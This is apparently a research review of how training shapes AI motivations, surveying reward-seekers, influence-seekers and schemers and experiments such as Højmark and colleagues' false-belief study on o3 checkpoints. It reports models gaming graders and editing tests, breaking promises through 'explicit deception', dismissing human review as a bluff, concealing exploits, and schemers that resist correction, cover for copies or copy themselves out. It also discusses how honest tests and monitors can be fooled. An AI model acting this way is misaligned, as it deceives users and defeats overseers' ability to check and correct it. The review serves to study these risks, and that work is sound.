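| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant appears | A sincere Assistant may turn bad because stories like this one often go that way |
| Shoggoth (an alien monster wearing the Assistant as a mask) | An agent with inhuman goals | In unusual situations, the model may stop playing any character and pursue those goals |

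They also consider a faithful actor, who has goals but sets them aside while playing the Assistant. We could not learn whether such an actor exists from anything the model does in character. The question matters only if the actor might some day leave the role, or if researchers could find the actor inside the network.

Training can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from characters in a text. For example, networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Marks and colleagues think that training is more likely to reuse characters that a language model can already simulate, because this is a simple way to produce the behaviour that developers reward. They expect part of this argument to weaken as companies do more reinforcement learning. But their impression is that thinking in terms of characters predicted behaviour as well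 as ever during 2025, even as reinforcement learning grew substantially.

When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, rather than writing a poem. A model that had only been through pretraining might do the same. They count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since an agent with its own goals might be expected to show them outside the chat format too. But a shoggoth that shows its own goals only in rare situations would also have continued the file, so this is weak evidence against that version.

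In another test, researchers wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task the model usually prefers, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user rather than reply as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, which varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, the model consistently favoured the side assigned to the task it preferred. The pretrained model it came from usually gave each side about 50%.

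This result is strong evidence against the idea that the trained model merely predicts what a user would write next. It is much weaker evidence for choosing among the other views, because at least three of them can explain it. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. On the narrative view, it has learned to predict stories in which things go as the Assistant would like. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have carried over into other text. None of the three views came with an advance estimate of how likely the result was, so it is hard to say which one it supports most.

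Repeating the coin flips while changing the model's activations might better separate the two explanations. Marks and colleagues describe a direction in some models' activations that seems to represent being an AI assistant. Pushing a model's activations the opposite way makes it respond as if it were not one. If the preference for heads comes from the Assistant's traits, it should shrink as they do, whereas at least some of it should remain if it belongs to a separate agent. If someone holds that the separate agent's preferences must always change along with the Assistant's, it is unclear what they mean by "separate".

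The router view raises a similar question about honesty. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play two characters, one whose knowledge runs to 2025 and one whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a dishonest version of the better-informed character. Or it might switch to the other character whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither character lies.

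Both versions give the same answer about the Olympics, so it would be pointless to argue from that answer about whether the model "lied." But they may differ if the user asks about an event in 2022 in the same conversation, because the dishonest character could answer and the character whose knowledge stops in 2020 could not. The difference also matters for lie detection, since a detector that looks for a character who knows the truth and hides it might catch the dishonest character but would miss the other, which misleads the user just as much.

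## Which hypotheses about what models pursue predict different behaviour?

People who disagree about what goals are still need to predict what a model will do when the task and the grader require different things. Some researchers expect powerful models to pursue reward for its own sake. Others expect them to have a collection of habits that reward has strengthened, or to pursue a long-term goal that has little to do with reward. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, point out that the arguments for all three hypotheses share the premise that a system with the motivation in question would score very well in training. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), they turn this premise into a method for comparing the hypotheses.

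### The behavioral selection model

The method starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI system that affect what the system does, perhaps only in certain situations. One example, from Turner, is a part of a robot's network that makes the robot reach out when it sees trash nearby.

A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions depend on it. In principle, researchers could measure this by removing the pattern and comparing the probabilities of the system's actions with and without it. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a coding model hard-codes the answer 80% of the time in some situation, and removing a certain pattern would lower this to 50%. The pattern's influence in that situation is then

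0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22

If removing the pattern changed nothing, its influence would be 0. This is only an illustration, because removing part of a network may not correspond to anything meaningful.

Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. In reinforcement learning, a pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that earns reward. To predict whether training will select a pattern, we ask what the pattern would make the system do, and how much those actions would add to the pattern's influence during deployment.

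This is often easier for the patterns that Mallen and Shlegeris call motivations. A system has a motivation to seek X if it favours actions that it believes will lead to X. They use the word only to describe how a system responds to its inputs, so the network need not contain anything that looks like a goal. They admit that the definition, like that of a utility function, can fit any behaviour, so a hypothesis about motivations has to be restricted, for example by requiring that the system seek the same X in many situations.

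Their main example is a coding agent. On each task, its reward is the number of tests that its program passes plus a score from a reward model. They draw the consequences of the agent's actions as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. The main path is roughly:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences, such as more paperclips

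Paperclips are the traditional example of an arbitrary goal. Passing tests also raises a copy of the reward in the developers' log files, but this copy doesn't affect training.

An agent could seek something at any point on this graph. Suppose it wants many paperclips to exist in the long run and knows that it can do more to bring this about once it is deployed. It will try to earn high reward now, so training will strengthen its desire for paperclips even though nobody rewarded it for making them.

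An agent that wants a high number in the log files will earn high reward as long as passing the tests is its best way to get that number. If it finds a way to edit the log files directly, doing so will not raise its reward, and training will stop favouring this motivation. Whether training favours a motivation can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do. Mallen and Shlegeris summarise this as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", provided that the correlation still holds when the agent tries to exploit it.

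### Three ways to get the highest score

Suppose a coding task comes with ten tests worth one point each, and one test is wrong, so a correct program passes nine. A reward model adds up to 5 points, but 2 of them depend on confident comments that add nothing to the program. An agent that just writes a good program earns 9 + 3 = 12. An agent that also passes the wrong test and adds the comments earns 10 + 5 = 15. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could lead an agent to earn all 15 points.

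Fitness-seekers pursue selection, or a close cause of it, for its own sake. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which pursues high reward on its current task. An influence-seeker instead tries to keep its influence over what the AI does in deployment, and will give up reward if this helps.

Schemers have a goal, such as making paperclips, that being selected would help them achieve. Their goals can depend on the situation and need not be sinister. Mallen and Shlegeris cite Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that has schemed to protect its concern for animal welfare in some contexts and its harmlessness in others. A schemer may not always get the full 15. It might give up influence for a better way to reach its goal, such as copying itself off the company's computers, or it might mistake a test for a real opportunity and reveal its scheming.

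A mixture of narrower drives can also earn 15 points, for example if one drive makes the agent pass every test and another makes it seek a high score from the reward model. Each drive has to correlate with reward only in the situations where it is active. Some drives may be habits with no aim beyond the action itself.

All of these agents would submit the same program, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, however many such tasks we watch. To say which is most likely, we have to rely on other considerations, which Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. These include:

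- Simplicity. One goal that works everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than many drives. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures.
- Number. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting to be selected, which would favour schemers. A commenter objected that such counting proves nothing without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. The objection seems right, since a network need not be equally likely to learn every goal.
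- Speed. A habit takes less computation than working out what will be rewarded, and working out what will be rewarded takes less than also remembering why one wants it.
- Disuse. A schemer's further goal may never change what it does in training. The part of the network that represents this goal could then wither, leaving a reward-seeker.

The variety of training also affects which motivations a model develops. When a model meets a new kind of task, its existing drives may not guide its behaviour, even if it knows what would score well. Training then strengthens more general motivations, such as reward-seeking, for much the same reason that *Physics of RL* predicts reward-seeking will spread when there are many environments. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one drive for each may be enough.

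A model motivated to do the task as asked, which is what developers usually intend, earned only 12 points in the example because the reward function was flawed. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by fixing the tests. They can also change the instructions to ask for what the grader rewards, a method called inoculation prompting. If they tell the model to pass every test, even a wrong one, an obedient model earns the extra point without learning to disobey.

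A lower score doesn't rule out the intended motivation. Many models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have raised their score, and so stay closer to what they learned in pretraining. A mostly well-intentioned model might also pick up a few bad habits that make up the difference in score. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat a motivation's fitness as important but not decisive evidence.

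### An offer that only some models should accept

Developers can separate the hypotheses by making the task and the grader conflict, as in the example of the faulty test suite. They can also run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the AI high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The AI knows that they will try to train this tendency away if it accepts. Redwood Research's follow-up, *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), describes a version in which developers give the AI full control of its own training process inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

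The table compares what five hypotheses predict in four situations. A task-completer here is a model that does what its developers or users intend. Predictions marked "Source" come from Mallen and Shlegeris, Redwood Research or Højmark and colleagues. Those marked "Inference" follow from the hypothesis but appear in none of these sources.

| | Ordinary training, where grader and task agree | Grader and task conflict during training | Honest test | Deployment without a grader |
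|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-completer | Does the task (source) | Does the task (source) | Declines, unless it takes the offer for an instruction (inference) | Does the task (inference) |
| Reward-seeker | Does the task (source) | Follows the grader (source) | Accepts, if it believes the offer (source) | Unclear, but may act as if it were still in training (source) |
| Influence-seeker | Does the task (source) | Follows the grader, unless this would cost it influence (source) | Declines (source) | Behaves well enough to stay deployed, but may take power if it safely can (source) |
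| Schemer | Does the task (source) | Follows the grader, unless another course serves its goal better (source) | Probably declines (source) | Tries to gain long-term power (source) |
| Mixture of drives | Does the task (source) | Follows the grader in the kinds of conflict it was trained on (source) | No prediction | No prediction |

Cases where the grader and the task conflict can distinguish a model that aims to complete the task from models with the other hypothesized goals, but they do little to distinguish those other models from each other.

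The honest test separates reward-seekers from influence-seekers and schemers only if the AI believes the offer. It may reasonably suspect that developers will interrupt it as soon as it accepts and train it not to accept again. If so, a refusal is weak evidence against reward-seeking. Good behaviour on a faulty test suite is similarly weak evidence when the model may have recognized the suite as a test.

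An acceptance could also mislead, because a schemer might accept if it thinks that developers will ignore one bad result or that any retraining won't change its real goal. A system that has only ever pursued reward might decline, because avoiding removal is a natural extension of what it has always done. Redwood Research says that declining for this reason would make the system an influence-seeker. Training alone could not have shown the difference, because the system had always gained reward and influence together.

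Using the test to improve a model can make the test unreliable. If developers train a reward-seeker to decline such offers, it may learn only to disbelieve them. If they discard every model that accepts, the remaining models may include influence-seekers and schemers. Once such checks decide which models get deployed, plain reward-seeking is no longer among the motivations most likely to be selected, but influence-seeking and scheming still are.

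The table does little to distinguish an influence-seeker from a schemer. According to Redwood Research, they differ mainly in how far ahead they look. An influence-seeker cares about its place in the coming deployment, while a schemer might care about what happens decades later. Developers could test for this difference by offering the AI something that serves a suspected long-term goal but requires it to give up its influence. For example, they could credibly promise a large donation to animal welfare if the AI reveals its motives and agrees to be replaced. A schemer that cared enough about animals might accept, whereas an influence-seeker should refuse.

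### When there is no grader

A reward-seeker's behaviour is hardest to predict in deployment, because its goal doesn't determine what it does if nobody is calculating a reward. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of reward-seeker. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that it is working for a real user and that nobody will ever use the conversation for training. One kind acts entirely on the remaining 0.1% chance and does whatever would be rewarded in training. The other kind gives reward only as much weight as its chance of being in training, so its other motivations, good or bad, determine what it does.

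A reward-seeker that always acts as if it were in training should do better in training, because it keeps seeking reward even when it wrongly thinks that training has ended. But training will do little to favour this kind of reward-seeker if a model in training is never as confident that it has been deployed as it will be after deployment.

For a mixture of drives, two cells in the table contain no prediction because the hypothesis doesn't specify which drives the model has. It could be used to explain almost anything a model does, so people have to name the drives in advance to test it. Suppose someone claims that a model has learned only to pass visible tests and to get high scores from reward models that favour confident comments. This claim predicts that the model won't cheat when a new grader rewards something else, such as short file names, even if the model knows what the grader rewards.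 A reward-seeker with the same knowledge would shorten the names.

Mallen and Shlegeris also mention a hypothesis that doesn't fit any row. When training penalizes a helpful model for failing an incorrect test, the model might come to believe that its developers want hard-coded answers, rather than come to want to hard-code them itself. It would then cheat as often as a reward-seeker. But if developers convinced both models that they wanted an honest program, this model should stop cheating, while a reward-seeker should continue if cheating would still score higher.

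### Three definitions of a reward-seeker

Some disagreements about whether models seek reward arise because researchers define "seeking reward" differently. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer only by how it chooses between reward and the task.

Mallen and Shlegeris use "reward-seeker" for a model that wants reward for its own sake and chooses actions because it believes they will lead to reward. Redwood Research also applies the term to models that want something very close to reward, such as the score a reward model would give.

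Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a monitor in deployment, where no training takes place. A model can be reward-seeking on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The definition applies whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The researchers say their usage is broader than that of earlier work.

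The same model can fit one definition and not another:

| Model | Turner's reward optimizer (2022) | Mallen and Shlegeris's reward-seeker | Reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips difficult tests out of habit, with no idea of a grader | Yes, if it reliably earns reward this way without doing the task | No | No |
| Leaves tasks undone to please the grader, in order to protect a long-term goal | Yes, if it does so reliably | No, it is a schemer | Yes |
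| Uses the grader's favourite coding style against the user's wishes, but always finishes the task | No | Only in part, if it also wants other things | Yes, to some degree |
| Behaves well only because it thinks a monitor is watching it in deployment | Not on this evidence | Not on this evidence | Yes |

The verdicts follow from the definitions, though none of these researchers has drawn up such a list. The example of the model that skips tests comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of the same study. They use it to show that a model can reward hack without seeking reward. A model can also care about its grader without reward hacking, because it may find that honest work scores best.

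A model can think about its grader without being a reward-seeker on their definition. It might reason at length about how the grader will score it and then ignore the conclusion, or even act against it. Researchers call such reasoning metagaming, and it shows that the model represents its grader but not that the grader's preferences affect what the model does.

Someone who reports that a model has become more reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense therefore doesn't contradict someone who says that the model is no reward optimizer. To find out whether they disagree, they could drop both terms and ask three questions. The first is whether the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, which Højmark and colleagues designed their method to test. The second is whether the model would leave a task undone to get a better score, and Turner's 2022 definition depends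 on the answer. The third is whether the model would still want the score if the score no longer served any other purpose, and Mallen and Shlegeris's definition depends on that.

### Why the answer might not matter

Some people doubt that these distinctions matter much in practice, especially the one between gaming tests and caring about the stored reward number, which rarely affects behaviour. Redwood Research partly concedes the point by using a wide definition of reward-seeker, which includes any model that wants a high score from the reward model, whether or not it cares about the stored number.

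A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's post objected more broadly that fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures could all behave well or badly in deployment. A reward-seeker might carry on as before or try to seize control of its reward, and a schemer might be protecting good goals. We would then learn little about a model's safety from knowing which kind it is, and it might be more useful to ask whether the model behaves the same way in training and in deployment.

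Mallen replied that this was technically true but that schemers are far more dangerous. A fitness-seeker will more likely than not behave in deployment much as it did in training, and its goals are limited in time and scale. Even a schemer with good goals is worrying, because it resists correction.

The distinctions also affect which safeguards are likely to work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives several examples:

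- Developers may be able to satisfy a reward-seeker cheaply, by promising it high reward as long as it doesn't appear to behave dangerously. This won't satisfy a schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible.
- A reward-seeker has little reason to protect other copies of itself. If it earns reward by reporting a copy's misbehaviour, it will probably report it. A schemer may cover for a copy that shares its goal.
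- A reward-seeker is less likely to try to seize power if it gets its reward after a short task, because there isn't enough time. The danger grows if it regards a whole deployment as one long task, so developers could divide large projects into small, separately rewarded parts. This should do less to restrain a schemer, whose goal extends beyond any one task.
- A fitness-seeker tries to do well only where somebody might check. This is a particular problem for AI safety research, where good work is hard to tell from work that merely looks good. Better grading would help here even if it left the model's motives unchanged, because the model would then have to do better work to get the same score.

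These arguments are persuasive against the claim that motives make no difference, though Redwood Research calls its analysis inherently speculative. They give weaker support for distinguishing wanting a high score from wanting a high number in memory, because developers can protect the computer that stores the number without knowing what the model wants.

### What the model leaves out

Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their model omits several things that may shape what AI systems pursue. One is the order of events in training. Suppose a model tries an obvious cheat early, gets caught and learns never to cheat. It may then miss a subtler cheat that would have earned more reward, and so end up with a motivation that isn't among the fittest. If much depends on such accidents, the causal graph will predict little. It may also predict little if AI systems someday do most of the work of building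 new ones and deliberately shape the new systems' motives in detail.

The post also omits reflection, which one reader who praised it thought would be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. Redwood Research describes how reflection could matter for a reward-seeker that finds strong evidence that nobody is rewarding it. The system might reflect on what else to pursue, and the result would be hard to predict. If it had even a slight concern for some long-term goal, that goal might win, because a desire for reward on the current task gives the system little reason to preserve that desire.

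AI systems may also change one another. If many copies of a model can read and write a shared memory, ideas that spread well there will affect behaviour even if training never rewarded them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this kind of cultural selection helps explain why xAI's chatbot Grok for a time called itself "MechaHitler". An ambitious goal would need to arise only once to spread this way. If one copy in a million adopted such a goal by chance, a company running ten million copies should expect about ten cases, even if it had tested a thousand copies before release and found none.

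Finally, the basic model assumes that training ends before deployment begins. A reader asked about AI systems that keep learning during deployment. Mallen answered that the causal graph can handle this by replacing "influence in deployment" with influence at a particular time. A prediction about an AI's motives would then have to specify a time, and a test the AI passed before release would become weaker evidence about it with each further round of learning.

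## What have experiments that separate the hypotheses found?

Task-completers, reward-seekers and schemers behave alike in ordinary training. To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations where the grader rewards something other than what the task asks for, or change what the model believes about its grader.

### Moving the coin

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues presented an experiment in which a network learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The network earned reward for collecting a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

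The network passed up reward it could easily have collected, so training on reward doesn't always produce a system that pursues whatever earned the reward. But this network had no concept of reward, so we can't infer much about language models from it. Developers can also prevent the failure by varying the coin's position during training, so that always running to the right stops scoring well. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail with a reward-seeker. A model that works out what each grader rewards will score highly however much developers vary its tasks, so training can't penalize its motive.

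In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for reward tampering by trying to lead a version of Claude step by step from milder cheating to rewriting its own reward function. Turner counts only 8 trials out of about 33,000 in which it rewrote the function, and he regards this result as what his 2022 essay predicted.

The result is good evidence that this model was not pursuing a high number in memory for its own sake, since a model with that goal should usually have taken the chance it noticed. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of reward-seeking. A model that pursues its grader's approval may predict that tampering would lose that approval. Turner himself said in December 2025 that nobody had experimental data on models that pursue reward without tampering.

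Since then, researchers have found models inspecting their graders. Versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training searched for or opened grading scripts in up to a third of samples on tests of reward-seeking. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. These models were trying to learn what would score well, which is different from changing how the score is calculated.

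### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

The July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues is the most direct attempt so far to test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. The researchers train two copies of a model on fictional documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer for-loops, which do the same job in several lines. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers count how many of the programs use comprehensions.

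A language model wrote the documents as news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other formats. In one, a script for an imaginary screencast, programs with list comprehensions pass 96% of code quality checks. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents (about 20 million tokens), half about graders and half about users. The documents describe what graders and users want, but never show an AI model complying, because the copies might then imitate that model.

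Describing only one party's preference was not enough to separate the hypotheses. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favours comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Adding to the documents that users want the opposite rules out this explanation.

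The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f)

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, and R is the share of programs that have it. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the rival has a gap of −100. A model that writes list comprehensions only out of habit has a gap of 0, because both copies have the same habit.

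A rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further, so the researchers also compute the gap in log-odds, where the odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate. Going from 90% to 99% and going from 50% to 59% are both rises of nine points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by 1.4.

The researchers set the grader against three other authorities: users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law is a baseline for the others, because a coding model has little reason to care about the law in the documents, a fictional "Digital Code Clarity Act" that prescribes a coding style. They also measured the three pairs that leave out the grader, such as users against EU law. If more training made a model better at following anyone the documents describe, the gaps in these pairs would grow too.

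To check that the method works, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, favored the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other tests, the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader over users.

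The researchers attribute this to the model version, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had worked least well on it. This is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users. But a small positive gap still doesn't rule out that developers trained a model to please users.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable. None had been through safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The three features of coding style were the use of comprehensions, the choice between single and double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. None of these affects whether a program is correct. With three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions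 for each, every checkpoint needed 36 separate copies.

Averaged over 14 tests, the gaps in favour of the grader grew during training. For each of the three pairs that include the grader, the researchers estimated a probability of 1.000 that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. For the other three pairs, the probabilities were 0.62, 0.98 and 0.84, and the changes were much smaller. On coding tasks that come with a moral dilemma, however, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

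Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers also tested honesty. To get a supervisor's permission to finish a coding task, the model has to promise never to use the file-editing tool that the task requires. One copy has learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other has learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, based on about 300 samples per rate. The log-odds gaps are calculated from these rates.

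| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

If the late checkpoint's only goal had been to finish tasks, both copies should have broken their promises about equally often. If it had followed OpenAI's leadership, the copy in the second column should have broken its promise more often. Instead, the copy in the first column broke its promise much more often. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to file a safety report for an airline whose planes would be grounded if the report gave the true sensor readings. The gap between the copies was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

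The late checkpoint already broke its promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning what the grader rewards did not turn an honest model into a liar. The large change was in the other copy, which mostly kept its promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both beliefs reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect this happened because all the documents discuss honesty and so make the model think about it more.

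### Models that researchers trained to exploit graders

If a model has learned only a particular trick for passing tests, its beliefs about what graders think of list comprehensions shouldn't affect how it writes code. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded any solution the unit tests accepted, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues then compared these models with the versions from before that training, using documents that never mention editing tests.

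On short Python tasks, for the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Each gap is the difference between two rates, each based on about 1,000 samples. Redwood had already formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly. The gaps were also generally larger for the trained models on three other tests and with the other features, though not for Kimi K2.5 on the promise-keeping task.

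So learning to cheat on tests seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general about pleasing graders. This is evidence that a habit of editing tests doesn't fully explain its behaviour. A mixture of drives could still explain it if one of them is a drive to please graders.

Anthropic researchers found evidence for the same conclusion in an experiment without reinforcement learning. In an earlier "auditing game", four teams had investigated a model that secretly exploited flaws in reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents about some fifty biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then trained it on pairs of answers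 to prefer the one that exploited more biases.

This second stage left out five biases, but it made the model exploit those five more often too. The model had only read that graders score these things highly and had never been reinforced for doing them. In a further stage, the researchers trained the model to conceal what it was doing, and automated questioning then almost never got it to admit this. They also found an internal feature that was active when the model recommended a film, when it wrote July as having 31.0 days, and when it read the documents about reward-model biases. This suggests that these behaviours share a mechanism, although in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text.

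In the original auditing study, Anthropic's researchers set out to produce a model that made reward its target. One reader thought this model contradicted Turner, because it had adopted that target without being told to. Such experiments show that a language model can learn to act on what it believes about graders, but they can't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

### Other explanations for the gap

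The o3 result might mean only that later checkpoints made better use of the documents. The late checkpoint mentioned them more often in its reasoning. On ten of the tests, the share of mentions in the longest fifth of reasoning passages rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model correctly recalled who wanted what. The gaps for the grader pairs still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. On those ten tests, however, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples, so the comparison rests on little data.

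The models also thought about the grader's preferences far more than about anyone else's. This could reflect a flaw in the documents or what the models care about. Results from the versions of gpt-oss-120b with known loyalties favour the second explanation. When the researchers asked them directly who preferred what, each version most accurately recalled the preferences of the party it had learned to please.

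An experienced model may also find it easier to believe that graders check quotation marks than that OpenAI's leaders care about them. If the documents about leaders become less believable as training proceeds, the grader will seem to gain influence. When asked how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for all the authorities, but the researchers call this weak evidence. They have not yet set the grader against an authority more closely connected to coding, such as Python's official style guide.

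Random variation between copies is a smaller worry than the narrow scope of the evidence. When the researchers used an earlier version of the method to train five copies on overlapping samples of documents, the final rates were all within four points of one another. But the o3 evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short, simple programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If another team found no gap in a new model, it would be hard to know whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed.

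Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show why a model follows its grader. Like the definition Højmark and colleagues use, it doesn't separate terminal from instrumental pursuit of approval. A reward-seeker, an influence-seeker and a schemer could all have a 78-point gap on the promise-keeping task.

The gap also leaves open how much of a model's everyday behaviour comes from seeking reward. One critic accepted that models adapt to what they believe graders want, but argued that many of their faults in ordinary use are closer to reflexes. A coding model may agree that its user dislikes exaggerated reports of success and then exaggerate again. A model flexibly pursuing approval should have stopped. One of the study's co-authors replied that this was a much weaker claim than the critic had seemed to make. By then they agreed that models can do both, and disagreed mainly about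 how common each is.

### Putting the conflict in the prompt

A much easier test is to tell a model in its prompt what the grader rewards. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a minimal version. The user asks for an even number, but a field in the same prompt contains a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did, whichever wording of the instructions the researchers used.

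The researchers then tried to rule out simple explanations. To test whether the model follows any conspicuous hint, they renamed the field. Over the course of training, the model increasingly followed the hint when they called the field a score or a grade, but not when they called it something undesirable, such as a cost or a loss. To test whether the model was confused about what they wanted, they told it that exploiting the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want this. The late checkpoint sometimes did it anyway. The model also followed hints written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, decoding them entirely in its reasoning.

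Threats of inspection didn't stop it either. In one version, the prompt included a warning that a human would review the model's reasoning if it disobeyed the user. The late checkpoint sometimes persuaded itself that this was a bluff, writing in one case that "there is no actual human review".

In the comments, readers and researchers disagreed about what kind of reward-seeker would do this. One commenter thought that only a model that cares about reward on the current task would take such obvious bait, since a schemer would avoid revealing itself. One of the researchers answered that a schemer might reasonably expect to get away with it, because developers rarely retrain a model heavily over a minor hack. This researcher thought "we can't tell what it is". Both made substantive points about what a schemer would believe, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

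Comparing checkpoints this way can also give inconsistent results. Højmark and colleagues ran their coding-style experiment with the conflicting preferences stated in the prompt. The method worked on models they had openly instructed to favour one party, and both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late checkpoint didn't consistently lean further. When the preferences were in the user's message, the late checkpoint's gap against users was larger than the early checkpoint's (69 points against 56), while its gap against leadership was about the same (48 against 50). When the preferences were in either of the other two parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five further tests with the conflict in the prompt or the workspace also gave no consistent order.

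The most likely reason is that a capable model notices the conflict and starts to reason about who is testing it and why. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, had gaps of 19 and 40 points in favour of the grader when the preferences were in the user's message. Adding one line that labelled the task "subtle_bug" changed the gaps to −9 and −5. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its motives. The toy environment is therefore good evidence that the late checkpoint sometimes puts reward before an explicit request, but weaker evidence about how much this tendency grew.

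### When a model writes about reward

Some of the evidence for reward-seeking comes from what models write before they act. On the promise-keeping task, the late o3 checkpoint wrote that OpenAI's leadership objects to broken commitments and that the grader would run unit tests. It followed with a plan to make the promise and break it, which it called "explicit deception". The researchers chose this transcript as an especially clear case.

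Turner gives four readings of a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X":

- **Loose language.** The model uses "reward" to mean doing well.
- **Imitation.** It has learned from its training text that AI systems reason about reward, and writes accordingly.
- **Instrumental reasoning.** It wants reward because reward helps it achieve something else.
- **Terminal valuation.** It wants reward for its own sake, which is what his 2022 essay argued against.

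Changing a model's beliefs can help test the first two readings. If "reward" only means doing well, learning that the grader prefers for-loops shouldn't lead a model to write them against its user's wishes. If the model is imitating a kind of text, it may write the sentence without changing what it does. If the model both writes such sentences and changes its behaviour to suit the grader, one of the last two readings becomes more likely, though a model could also imitate a reward-seeking AI in its actions. The sentence itself can't be used to tell the last two readings apart.

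What models write about graders is also an unreliable guide to what they do. On tests of reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at it in 39–42%. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

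However, in one transcript with the conflict in the prompt, the late o3 checkpoint used single quotation marks even though it had noted that the grader preferred double ones and that this would decide its score. Before choosing, it speculated that the test might be about obeying the higher authority. Reasoning about oversight became more common between the early and late checkpoints, but explicit statements about targeting the grader stayed roughly level on most groups of tests.

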